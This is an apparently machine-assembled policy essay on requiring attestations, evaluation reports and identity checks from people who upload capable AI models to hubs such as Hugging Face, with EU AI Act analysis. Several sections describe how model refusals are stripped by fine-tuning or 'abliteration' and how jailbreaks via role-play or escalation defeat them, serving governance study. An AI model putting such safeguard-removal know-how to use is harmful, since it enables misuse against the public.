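# Uploader attestations and identity verification for capable AI models on public model hubs

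## How models reach public hubs and who uploads them

A model hub is a website where users upload AI model files for others to download. The most widely used is Hugging Face. Others include ModelScope, which is based in China, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. Almost anyone can publish a model on these hubs. The uploader can be a person, an organisation or an automated account, and may have had no part in training the model. Visitors rely mostly on what the uploader chose to write to learn where a new model came from and whether anyone tested it.

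Some proposals would place more requirements on people who upload capable models, meaning models that could materially help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a biological weapon or cause other serious harm. Uploaders might have to make an attestation, which is a statement of fact or a commitment from an identifiable account that is held responsible for it. For example, they might attest that they ran certain tests or left certain safeguards in place. Or they might have to pass identity verification, in which the hub or a third party checks that an account belongs to a particular real person or organisation. Banks do this under the name "know your customer" (KYC), and regulators have proposed requiring cloud providers to do the same. Hardly anyone has explicitly proposed either scheme for model hubs. Most writing on hubs is about moderating models that are already online.

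### Why nobody can recall a published model

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program that reads them gives useful answers. Someone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests, so it can monitor how they use the model and block accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

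A hub can delete a model's page, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, which work without a connection to the hub. According to Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which the non-profit expanded in 2024 to cover hubs, the original developer effectively cannot shut down systems that others build on released weights. Even a restricted release can leak. Gorwa and Veale (2024) note in *Moderating model marketplaces* that Meta first offered its LLaMA language model only to researchers, and that people quickly put it on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network.

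Removing a model from a hub still has some effect. Hugging Face told the US government in 2024 that a platform can drastically reduce a model's availability by taking it down, but conceded that this doesn't stop people from sharing it by torrent. The company gave no figures and has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible, since most people will download a model from wherever it is easiest to get. Timing therefore matters for attestations, because a hub has the most control over a capable model before the first public download.

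Many of the files on a hub are derivative models, made by modifying other models. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Merging combines the weights of several models, and quantising stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Hugging Face also hosts "abliterated" models, modified to remove the original's tendency to refuse harmful requests. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that stripping the safeguards from an open model sometimes takes only minutes. A developer's test results for the original may therefore not hold for the derivative, even if both have the same model name in their titles.

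### Three million models and a pending sale

In September 2026 NVIDIA counted more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models on Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale had reported just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. If the two counts measure the same thing, the hub grew by about 2,400 models a day between them. Fortune (2026) put Hugging Face's annualised revenue at roughly $150 million. At that growth rate, this is about $170 for each model added in a year, which would not buy much expert testing. Any scheme for uploaders would have to single out the few capable models, and someone other than the hub would probably have to test them.

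NVIDIA published its count when it announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which also reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA a fundamental distribution point for AI. NVIDIA has promised to keep the hub open to every model builder. It says it is the largest contributor of open models and data there, with more than 500 models. Once the sale closes, NVIDIA would set the rules for uploaders while being one of the most prolific, which could create a conflict of interest if those rules ever required deciding whose attestations to believe.

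### An upload on Hugging Face

The June 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* lists the steps of a release. The uploader works from an account, and the first half of the model's web address is the name of that account or of an organisation. The checklist does not include proof of identity, and Gorwa and Veale observed that hubs did not verify users' contact details.

The uploader puts the weights into a repository, a folder with its own page. Hugging Face prefers the safetensors file format to the older pickle format, because a pickle file can run code on the machine that opens it. The model is documented on a page called the model card. The card begins with metadata for search engines and software: the task, languages, licence, training datasets and, for a derivative, the base model. Free text below the metadata covers the model's design, intended uses, training, benchmark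 scores, and known limitations and biases. Hugging Face recommends these contents as a way to make a release clear and visible, and a button fills the page with placeholder text for the uploader to replace. The passages on intended uses and limitations are the closest thing on the card to an attestation, but they don't have to follow any particular form. Hugging Face also offers an add-on that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata, so an account holder could publish statements without ever reading them.

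Uploaders can put test scores in a separate file, which is also optional. Hugging Face's sample entry records a score of 76.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the date, a link to the source and the name of the user who reported it. Other people may submit scores for a model they did not upload, and the hub marks these with a "community" badge. The hub can therefore already record dated claims from named accounts, but it uses this feature for benchmarks of ability. No step in the checklist concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, and neither Western law nor any other major Western hub appears to require uploaders to certify such tests.

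To publish, the uploader switches the repository from private to public in its settings. The checklist mentions no review by Hugging Face staff at this point. For models with dual-use concerns (useful for harm as well as good), Hugging Face recommends gated access, under which downloaders must first meet the uploader's conditions, such as accepting a licence and sharing contact details. Gorwa and Veale suspected that this gate was "friction theatre" because nobody verified the details. They also mention a stricter gate for LLaMA 2, where Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list from outside the hub.

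Hugging Face's August 2023 list of prohibited content covers malware, sexual content involving minors, sexual content without the consent of the people shown, disinformation, breaches of an applicable licence, and content that promotes high-risk activities such as weapons development. Gorwa and Veale reproduce the list, which the company may have revised since. Much of its wording concerns what a model was designed for or what it promotes, so a general-purpose model that could help a novice with a pathogen is not clearly covered if its card doesn't promote such use. Hugging Face enforces its rules mostly after publication, when it can add warnings, gate a model or remove it.

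### Four uploaders

The same form serves very different people. Take four invented ones.

A large laboratory publishes a new model from its organisation's account. It trained the model, employs people who test for dangerous capabilities, and could report their findings in detail. It is already well known, so it could prove its identity with very little effort.

A university group fine-tunes the laboratory's model to answer medical questions, much as the real Meditron adapts Meta's Llama to medicine. The group knows what it changed, but it knows only what the laboratory disclosed about the original model's training data and safety tests. The doctoral student who uploaded the files may have left by the time anyone asks about them.

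A hobbyist might fine-tune and quantise models in the evenings and publish them under an invented name that she has used for years. She is pseudonymous rather than anonymous, because she has a lasting name with a reputation attached to it. She has no test laboratory or lawyer. Individuals like her matter more on hubs than one might expect. Gorwa and Veale found that the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023 included a speech recogniser, fine-tuned from one of Facebook's models, that a Brazilian PhD student had uploaded.

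An impostor can open an account under a name that resembles a laboratory's, copy its model card word for word and attach a different file, as somebody did to OpenAI in May 2026. The copied card would include any attestation in the original, so only a check on who is behind the account would distinguish the two. The same check would reveal a hobbyist's legal name but would not show the hub whether her models are safe.

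### What people have proposed since 2023

In a paper first circulated in November 2023, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai dealt with troublesome uploads. Their opening case is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2022, after his chatbot had posted on the board over 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the one-click demonstration. The staff eventually blocked access, saying they could find no licence or gate that would confine the model to research. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model, but identity verification and an honest attestation would have told it nothing new, because Kilcher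 had acted under his own name and explained in a video what the model was.

Civitai tied a safety check to the uploader's own declaration. If an uploader marked a model as representing a real person or a minor, a human moderator would review new images from it before they appeared on the site. Gorwa and Veale thought people who set out to make abuse material were unlikely to volunteer for this review. Reporters at 404 Media, a technology news site, found that Civitai had been slow to remove models built to depict celebrities nude. Unless someone checks these declarations, they identify only the models that uploaders label honestly.

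Under US copyright law, developers who contest a takedown must identify themselves. Gorwa and Veale found more than forty notices between June 2021 and September 2023 in which GitHub had offered to connect developers with legal help for challenging a takedown. They could not tell whether anyone accepted, and they suggest that some developers would rather lose a project than give a name that could draw a lawsuit. These cases involve ordinary software, so they apply to models only by analogy.

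Gorwa and Veale's study groups what hubs do into four practices, which affect different people. Login walls and gates apply to downloaders. Licences with conditions on use bind anyone who runs or modifies a model, including uploaders of derivatives. In 2023, for example, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, saying that the licence of the underlying software prohibited political activities. Safety filters require work from developers and hubs, while the fourth practice, making policy in public, involves only the hubs. The study's main recommendation is a standard "evidence pack" showing what a complaint about a model should contain, which people who complain would have to provide. None of the study's practices or recommendations would require uploaders to certify anything.

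Partnership on AI went further in 2024 by dividing the duties among everyone who handles an open model. It proposed that developers test for misuse, both internally and with outsiders, and try fine-tuning the model towards harm. People who make derivatives would have secondary responsibility for this testing. Hubs should take structured reports of violations and judge whether a model's documentation is complete. For models that meet certain criteria, a hub could optionally review the documentation before hosting the model, to determine whether it had undergone appropriate testing and risk assessment. This option is the closest these proposals come to an uploader attestation. The uploader would have to submit documentation and someone at the hub would read it, but nobody would sign a certificate or repeat a test.

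Partnership on AI lists objections to its own idea of having hubs review models before release. Developers release frequent revisions, and reviewing each one first would slow them down. Some models are developed in public from the start, so it is hard to say when the review should happen. A hub that approves models in advance could also become their publisher and lose its standing as a neutral platform. The same guidance contains an argument for placing duties on uploaders, though Partnership on AI does not press it. Enforcement depends on user logins, so a hub can govern its registered uploaders more effectively than the people who download models.

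That year, in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered bans on wide distribution, staged release, licences for firms that receive weights, and official approval of developers' release terms. It compared these restrictions with continuous monitoring of the models and with leaving open release unrestricted. The restrictions would place duties on developers and recipient firms, but none would require an attestation from the uploader. NTIA also noted that people make synthetic sexual abuse images with models far smaller than the 10 billion parameters the government used to define a dual-use model, so any rule for "capable" models based on size alone will miss them.

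By 2026 the debate was about whether governments should review open-weight models at all. In July the chief executive of NVIDIA shared an industry letter that, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, urged the US government not to impose undue limits on such models. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. In August Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued instead that developers of both open and closed models should undergo a mandatory risk review, and that models that fail should be banned. He thinks a ban on downloadable files could be enforced because people would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and US law reaches both. He compares any evasion that remains to evasion of gun bans and copyright law, which governments enforce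 even though some people break them.

MacCarthy would make the hub enforce rules against developers but require nothing of people merely for uploading. That works for a laboratory that uploads its own models. It is much less clear how it would deal with a hobbyist who modifies a model that passed review and uploads it under a name reviewers don't know. MacCarthy grants that people can remove safeguards after a review and reasonably says that this doesn't excuse developers from including them. He does not say who should vouch for the modified copy.

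## Certifying the evaluations and safeguards of a model

An account can be held to an attestation only if the statement is dated, refers to one specific model file, and is precise enough that someone could later show it to be false. If it covers only "our model", the uploader can replace the weights and leave the old statement in place. If the attestation is a promise, such as to publish new test results with every revision, others must be able to check whether the account kept it.

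Model cards, licences, audits and safety cases all resemble attestations. A model card may contain only remarks too general for anyone to refute. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a card can pass on information but cannot set limits on use or settle who is responsible for what. A licence tells downloaders what they may do with a model, but an uploader can grant one without knowing how the model behaves. In an audit, someone other than the uploader examines the model, so readers rely on the auditor's word instead of the uploader's. A safety case, used for nuclear plants and railways, is a complete argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Attestations could supply some of the evidence for one, but a public upload has no given setting because the uploader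 doesn't know who will run the model or why.

### What would make each claim false

"I ran test T with result R" is the most modest claim an uploader can make about safety, and the easiest to check. It is true if she ran the test on the file she published, not an earlier version, under the settings she reports, and got the score she reports. When the weights are open, anyone with the test questions and a suitable machine can check the claim by running the test again. A cryptographic proof of the original run would make rerunning it unnecessary.

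A true test result can still mislead if the uploader ran the test twenty times and reported the best score, or trained the model on the questions beforehand. Refusal tests can also mislead, because a model that refuses nearly every blunt request for malware may comply when the same request is presented as fiction or made in small steps. Chae and colleagues drafted a template for a "safety card" with separate lines for direct requests, paraphrases, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The template also has lines for the size of the test set and who or what graded the answers.

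"I applied safeguard S" is a claim about what the uploader did before publication. Outsiders can check some of these claims by testing the model. For example, if a laboratory says it trained the model to refuse requests for malware, anyone can send such requests. But if it says it removed virology papers from the training data, the proof is in its own records, and outsiders can only test the model for the gap in knowledge that the removal should have left.

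The claim can also be true even if the safeguard does little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that some teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering the training data, while another team found its filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The paper adds that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out, which makes the results hard to compare. Readers therefore learn very little from an uploader who attests only that she "filtered the training data".

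"This model is safe" is a different sort of claim, because a single successful misuse would refute it however many tests the model had passed. If a tester sends *n* independent harmful requests and the model handles every one correctly, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand correct responses are therefore still compatible with about three failures per thousand requests. This bound holds only for requests like those in the test, sent to the model as published. A malicious user will choose other requests and, with open weights, can also change the model.

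### Safeguards that the next user can remove

A safeguard is easier to remove when it is outside the model's weights. Some developers publish a separate filter that screens questions and answers. Casper and colleagues call such filters valuable but trivial to disable, since a user who has the weights can run the model without them. Refusals trained into the weights take slightly more effort to remove. Fine-tuning can erase them, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

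Safeguards seem harder to undo when the model never learned the relevant knowledge. Filtering whole fields of science out of the training data appears to protect more durably than filtering for toxicity or training the model to refuse. Even so, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at best make this difficult.

An honest statement about a safeguard therefore needs to include a date, what the developer did before release, and how much effort its own testers needed to undo the safeguard. Chae and colleagues' template has a line for that effort. If someone else removes the safeguard a week after release, the developer's statement was still honest. But a hub would be giving its users false information if it treated that statement as covering every copy and variant in circulation.

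### One form, two uploaders

Chae and colleagues' template has nine sections, most of them full of checkboxes, and few people who publish models in their spare time would finish it. The shorter form below keeps what an outsider could check or would most want to know. The two examples use invented entries for two of the fictional uploaders introduced earlier, the large laboratory and the hobbyist who publishes under a lasting pseudonym.

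| Field | Laboratory | Pseudonymous fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| File | Fingerprint of the published weights, 1 September 2026 | Fingerprint of her own weights, 20 September 2026 |
| Base model | None; trained from scratch | The laboratory's September release, fine-tuned on 3,000 short stories, then quantised |
| Tests and versions | (a) 300 unpublished questions on handling viruses, version 2. (b) 1,000 harmful requests, version 5 | 200 harmful requests from a public set, version 1.1 |
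| Settings | (a) Refusals trained away first; web search allowed. (b) Model as published; one answer per request | One answer per request; another model graded the answers and she checked 50 grades; same requests put to the base model |
| Results | (a) 38% correct; biology graduates with web search, 41%. (b) Refused 968 of 1,000 | Her model refused 148 of 200; the base model refused 189 of 200 |
| Safeguards | Removed texts on enhancing viruses, about 0.2% of training data; trained refusals; testers undid the refusals in two hours | Added none; did not set out to remove any |
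| Known gaps | Harmful requests in English and Chinese only; no test of modified copies beyond (a) | No test of biology or hacking ability; English only; no knowledge of the base model's training beyond its card |

(A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, which comes out differently if anyone alters the file.)

The laboratory's 1,000 harmful requests measure what an ordinary user would get from the unmodified model. Before asking the virus questions, the testers trained away the model's refusals, as a determined misuser would, so the score measures the model's knowledge even where the original model would refuse to answer. The virus score matters more for open weights, but it is also harder for outsiders to confirm because the laboratory keeps the questions private to stop them from leaking into training data. Readers must either trust the laboratory or find an auditor it will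 allow to see the questions.

The hobbyist has both the original model and her fine-tuned version, so she can give each the same 200 requests. She finds that refusals fell from 189 to 148, although she trained only on short stories. Nobody else could have measured this before the upload, because nobody else had her version. Afterwards, anyone who doubts her result can download the public test and both models and repeat the work in an afternoon.

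The uploader knows only which base model file she downloaded and how it answered her. She did not see the laboratory choose its training data or run its virus questions, so if she copied its statement about the removed texts into her own form, she would be certifying something she could not check. If the statement proved false, people could fairly ask why she had signed it. She would also be describing the original weights, although she had published different ones. The template by Chae and colleagues makes the same distinction. It lets a derivative's card refer to the base model's card but not copy it verbatim, and it applies the original findings only to the original release. The fingerprint works better than a copied paragraph because a hub can use it to link her page to the laboratory's own statement, which leaves the laboratory answerable for it.

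A reviewer may learn more from a fine-tuner's description of the change than from the tests. Training on three thousand short stories is unlikely to teach a model much virology. If she had trained it on virology papers instead, the laboratory's 38% would no longer be a reliable measure of her version's knowledge of virology, and she probably couldn't run a reliable test herself.

An optional evaluation form puts honest uploaders at a disadvantage. If one uploader's page reports a 74% refusal rate and a rival's page reports nothing, a casual visitor may well prefer the rival. A hub could correct this by requiring the form for a defined class of models, or by ranking a blank form below a poor result.

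### What uploaders write at present

Few uploaders document anything like this, according to the largest count, which is now two years old. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, collected 700,072 repositories from Hugging Face on 15 June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that looked ready for use. Of these, 15.9% documented an evaluation, 2.2% documented risks or limitations, and 0.7% did both. A heading for risks appeared on 21.6%, so about nine in ten of those headings were followed only by blanks or automatic filler such as "More information needed". A hub that only adds a mandatory field should expect most entries to be similarly empty.

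Single-member accounts uploaded 86% of the ready models, and the risk section of a model card is hard for one person to write. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study whose respondents found that this section took the longest and was the most difficult to complete. Companies, universities and non-profits all documented risks more often than the average uploader.

The same team examined what else was associated with a risk section, using 7,093 models whose size and training data were known. The odds of a risk section were about two and a half times as high when the uploader had reported an evaluation, after adjusting for team size, popularity, model size and other differences. This is mildly encouraging for attestations, since people who test their models seem readier to write about faults. But among 789 language models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, a rise of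 one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of a risk section. These are correlations and do not show why. One plausible reason is that people competing for a high rank see nothing to gain from listing weaknesses.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and they counted 376 (75.2%) with safety-specific content. This figure is not comparable with the 2.2% reported by Chakraborti and colleagues, who checked whether the risk section was filled in for every model that seemed usable, whereas Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the most popular models for keywords. Their keyword list is also broad. Any word beginning "capabilit-" counts as a mention of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, which may account for a good share of the 256 cards they found in that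 category.

The safety sections of model cards often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without stating what anyone tested, how the model failed or under what pressure. Many cards also omit which other models supplied training examples or feedback, so readers cannot tell where a model's refusal behavior came from. In the cards studied, a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how fully its card covered these subjects. The developer's identity mattered far more. Meta and Google wrote a good deal, while Alibaba's Qwen team wrote little about some of the most downloaded models on the hub. User demand alone has evidently not produced good documentation.

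Chae and colleagues address the objection that developers will describe their own models favourably. They reply that selective disclosure becomes harder when a model's card, use policy and licence all have to agree. This is a weak safeguard, since one developer writes all three and can make them agree on a falsehood. Their second reply is better: outside audits, checks by the hub and community tests could back up the cards. In making it, they concede that self-reporting alone is not enough. On the burden of disclosure, they point out that people who read model cards are more expert than people who read nutrition labels. That may be so, but the burden falls on the writers, most of whom work alone.

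### Nineteen people who make models by themselves

*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews about safety rules with 19 individual creators, each lasting 75 to 90 minutes. All 19 lived in the United States and made image models by retraining existing ones. Seventeen had other full-time jobs, and the other two built models on commission. The researchers showed them a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules, with bans on models that depict minors, real people or illegal sexual content, and asked how they would comply. The interviews therefore concern hub rules directly, although the researchers did not ask the creators to sign a certificate.

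All of them accepted that models for making child sexual abuse images, or realistic pictures of identifiable people, lead to further harm once released. Twelve wanted platforms to firmly ban seriously harmful models, and believed creators share responsibility for keeping a platform safe. Some thought strict rules would attract more users. Seven objected to strict rules. They agreed that their models should not produce explicit harm, but doubted they could confidently call their own models safe, because they had not made the models they started from and could not see what users did afterwards. One freelance maker of realistic portraits accepted responsibility for building his model ethically but added, "I can't control how every user plays it".

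The twelve and the seven were not cleanly divided. Kang and colleagues quote a designer of football memes who supported restrictions that protect minors and curb hate speech, but complained that a ban on models of real people would also cover his jokes. Others wanted to know which training images a rule allowed, because they could not act on the phrase "take care not to include". Another creator, asked why people kept making sexually offensive models, said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences wanted such models.

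Several creators already tested models in ways that could support a statement about tests. One computer science student tried other people's models with a fixed set of prompts and chose the safer ones to build on. A creative technologist began testing each model before using it after finding harmful output while remixing models. Creators also ran lists of likely prompts and forbidden words on their own models during training. They could state which prompts they had tried and what the models produced, and most of the seven objectors' doubts would not apply to such a statement. A box marked "I certify that this model is safe" would force the same people to either lie or leave the hub.

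Uploaders would have more trouble with questions about a model's origins. The technologist said that Civitai had "no authentic models", because most combine several others. Some creators had trained on images scraped from the web without confirmed licences, so listing their datasets truthfully might expose them to a lawsuit. The researchers showed the group a mock-up of a disclosure tool with fields for base models, datasets, fine-tuning methods and safety validation, which is about as close as the study came to an attestation form. Eight participants saw it mainly as a way to get credit, set limits on use and protect themselves. Kang and colleagues warn that creators may exaggerate or omit what they took from others when they use such tools to build a reputation.

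Hubs already have no control over some of this activity. The study's table of participants lists 12 of the 19 as sharing models on private Discord servers, which are closed chat groups, and six of those 12 list no other outlet. Creators who kept to private channels said they trusted the members and felt less need to write disclaimers there. The proportion should not be generalized to all uploaders, because the researchers recruited partly through Discord and asked participants to pass on the invitation. We can also learn little from 19 American makers of image models about people who fine-tune language models, whose derivatives are more likely to help with a cyberattack.

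### What registries would have developers state

Proposals for official registries concern developers and governments, so they apply to model hubs only by analogy. The fullest, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), proposes that each national government keep a database of the most advanced models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it to the public. The entry would give the developer's details, the model's size and architecture, the computing power and data used in training, whether the weights are open, how they are secured, and the methods and results of any evaluations the developer had carried out. The developer would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

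McKernon and colleagues want developers to report information they already have, and they reject licensing and mandatory standards for now because they consider the science of safety testing immature. The word "any" means that a developer who had run no test for dangerous abilities could say so and still register. The registry would collect claims of the form "I ran test T with result R" without requiring anyone to state that a model was safe. This is sensible if testing is immature, but it also means the registry would hold the least information about the most careless developers.

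They would set the threshold for registration just above the most capable models of 2024, using size, computing power and training data as proxies for capability, to keep thousands of harmless models off the register. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so the leading ones have probably passed that threshold since, judged by capability. A hobbyist's variant of such a model is a harder case, because it would be about as capable as the original but its maker would know almost none of the information the register requires.

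Existing schemes are narrower. McKernon and colleagues describe China's algorithm registry, where providers of certain services must file their name, field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, mainly so that the state can manage effects on public opinion. New York City has registered its own agencies' algorithmic tools since a 2019 mayoral order. A 2023 US executive order would have required developers to report adversarial test results for the very largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues note that it applies only above 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out most open-weight models.

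### What the EU requires of a provider

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding duty on people who publish models. It applies to the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering a model for download as putting it on the market, so an upload to a public hub can qualify. The FAQ treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is a rule of thumb and allows exceptions above and below it. When the rule was new, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and another 126 possible ones.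 Even if all of them were on Hugging Face, they would make up only about one in 9,000 of its models.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, including details of the training process and the data used for training and testing. It must also give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Most of this information goes to officials or business customers, and a person browsing a hub would see only the training summary.

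The Act places heavier duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must run the tests as well as report them, but meeting these duties does not certify that the model is safe.

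A provider that releases a model as open source need not keep documentation for officials, supply it to downstream firms or appoint a representative, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and license the model for anyone to use, modify and share for free. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. Many of the models that people download from hubs are therefore exempt from the duty to document testing.

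A provider can restrict downloads without losing the exemption. According to LexBlog, the Commission allows reasonable safety measures such as verifying users. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that collecting personal data in return for access counts as payment, unless the provider does so strictly for security and without commercial gain.

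Most people who modify a model never become providers. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The threshold does not apply to the original developer, because the Commission regards its later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). In a joint project the provider is usually the coordinator, which could matter to a university group or volunteer collective that trains a large model.

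The hobbyist is very unlikely to reach the threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations (a third of 10²³). A fast consumer graphics card manages perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second, so she would have to run it continuously for more than ten years. If she did cross the threshold with an ordinary model, she would have to document only her changes and the new training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a firm that crossed it with a systemic-risk model would take on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

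The Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts, but the Commission will enforce the Act on that basis, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. The rule spares hobbyists obligations they could not meet, but it is based on how much computing a modification takes, which is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the risk. Someone who strips the refusals from a model with systemic risk may need only minutes of computing, far below the one-third threshold, and so has no duty to document the change, even though the original developer has documented the safeguards that were removed.

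## Declaring what a model is for

Someone who removes a model's refusals could declare its intended use in one line, such as "for authorised security testing" or "for writing fiction". Anyone with the file can repeat a reported test and perhaps refute the result, but they can't check a declaration of intended use this way, because it describes what the uploader wants people to do with the file. For example, two accounts could upload identical weights, one to train malware analysts and the other for entertainment. Both declarations could be true, and if one were a lie, testing the weights would not show which.

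The declaration does not bind downloaders either. If a hobbyist declares that her model is for fiction and a stranger uses it to write phishing emails, her statement is still true, because it described her own purpose. A licence can forbid the stranger's use because he accepts its terms when he downloads the model, but he does not agree to a purpose stated on a model card. Her declaration is false only if she was insincere when she made it, and the evidence of that is usually outside the model, for example in her private messages or in an advertisement on a crime forum. Very narrow models are an exception. If someone declares that an add-on is "for research" but trained it to produce nude pictures of one named politician, the file itself shows that the declaration is false.

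### The case for a duty to declare

Nobody seems to have made a full case for compulsory declarations on model hubs, but a case with three premises can be built from the way hubs already moderate.

A declaration creates a record. If an uploader writes "network defence" on the hub and then offers the same file to ransomware gangs, the hub has a dated statement from her account to compare with the offer.

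Voluntary labels already form a rough record of this kind, and most of what is known about the number of abliterated models comes from them. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 such models, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, including models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". That is about one in 460 of the models NVIDIA counted on the hub two months later. ThreatDown, a security vendor, found that more than 6,000 models with such labels had 22 million downloads in 30 days.

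*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), the most detailed study of uncensored models, searched the names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak", and found 8,608 repositories of language models. It then tested 20 of the modified models with unsafe requests, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions. On average they complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported a similar result from a benchmark on terrorist misuse, which found almost no guardrails on abliterated models.

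The 8,608 repositories are not all comparable with the roughly 6,000 in the later counts, because the search words included "roleplay", which also catches interactive fiction models whose makers may not have removed the refusals. Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times. The study's finding that the top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads is more useful for policy. It means a hub could cover most downloads by reading the declarations of a small minority of accounts.

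The objection to this premise is that the record contains only what uploaders choose to write. Anyone can type "for research purposes only." These counts omit any model that someone stripped of its refusals and published without saying so.

Requiring uploaders to declare a model's purpose is also supposed to keep out openly harmful releases. Few hubs would knowingly accept a model declared to be for writing ransomware. But a refused uploader can change the declaration and submit the same file, so the rule would exclude only people who are frank or careless. Excluding them still helps, because a criminal with little skill has to find a suitable model before he can use it, and a plain label makes that easier. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone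 creates an obvious risk.

The remaining premise is that a declaration gives the hub grounds for removal. Gorwa and Veale describe three bases on which a hub could judge a model: the use its developer intends, misuse that has already happened, and the use its capabilities make likely. They compare these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest basis for a hub to apply, because detecting misuse takes monitoring and predicting it takes expertise.

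Gorwa and Veale point out, however, that a hub can often infer a model's purpose from its title and description. Hubs also already have the power to act. Hugging Face's first terms of service, from 2021, let it remove anything at its sole discretion. A compulsory declaration would give hubs a simpler reason to remove a model, because they could show that its uploader had lied instead of having to prove that the model was dangerous.

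Grounds for removal are also of little use if the host doesn't act on them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that one user was hosting more than a dozen tools explicitly intended for making deepfake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. The tools broke the hub's content policy, and their purpose was clear from how they were presented. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations the year before, but many others were still online. The hub might treat a model for cyberattacks differently, but this case shows that a model can stay online for a long time even when its declared purpose breaks the rules.

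### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A pseudonymous account called Audnai had published it with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, without the reference to cyber. Users had to accept conditions to access its files, and Audnai claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its maker's own tests. The account also still offered an "unrestricted" version of another model, Kimi K3.1.

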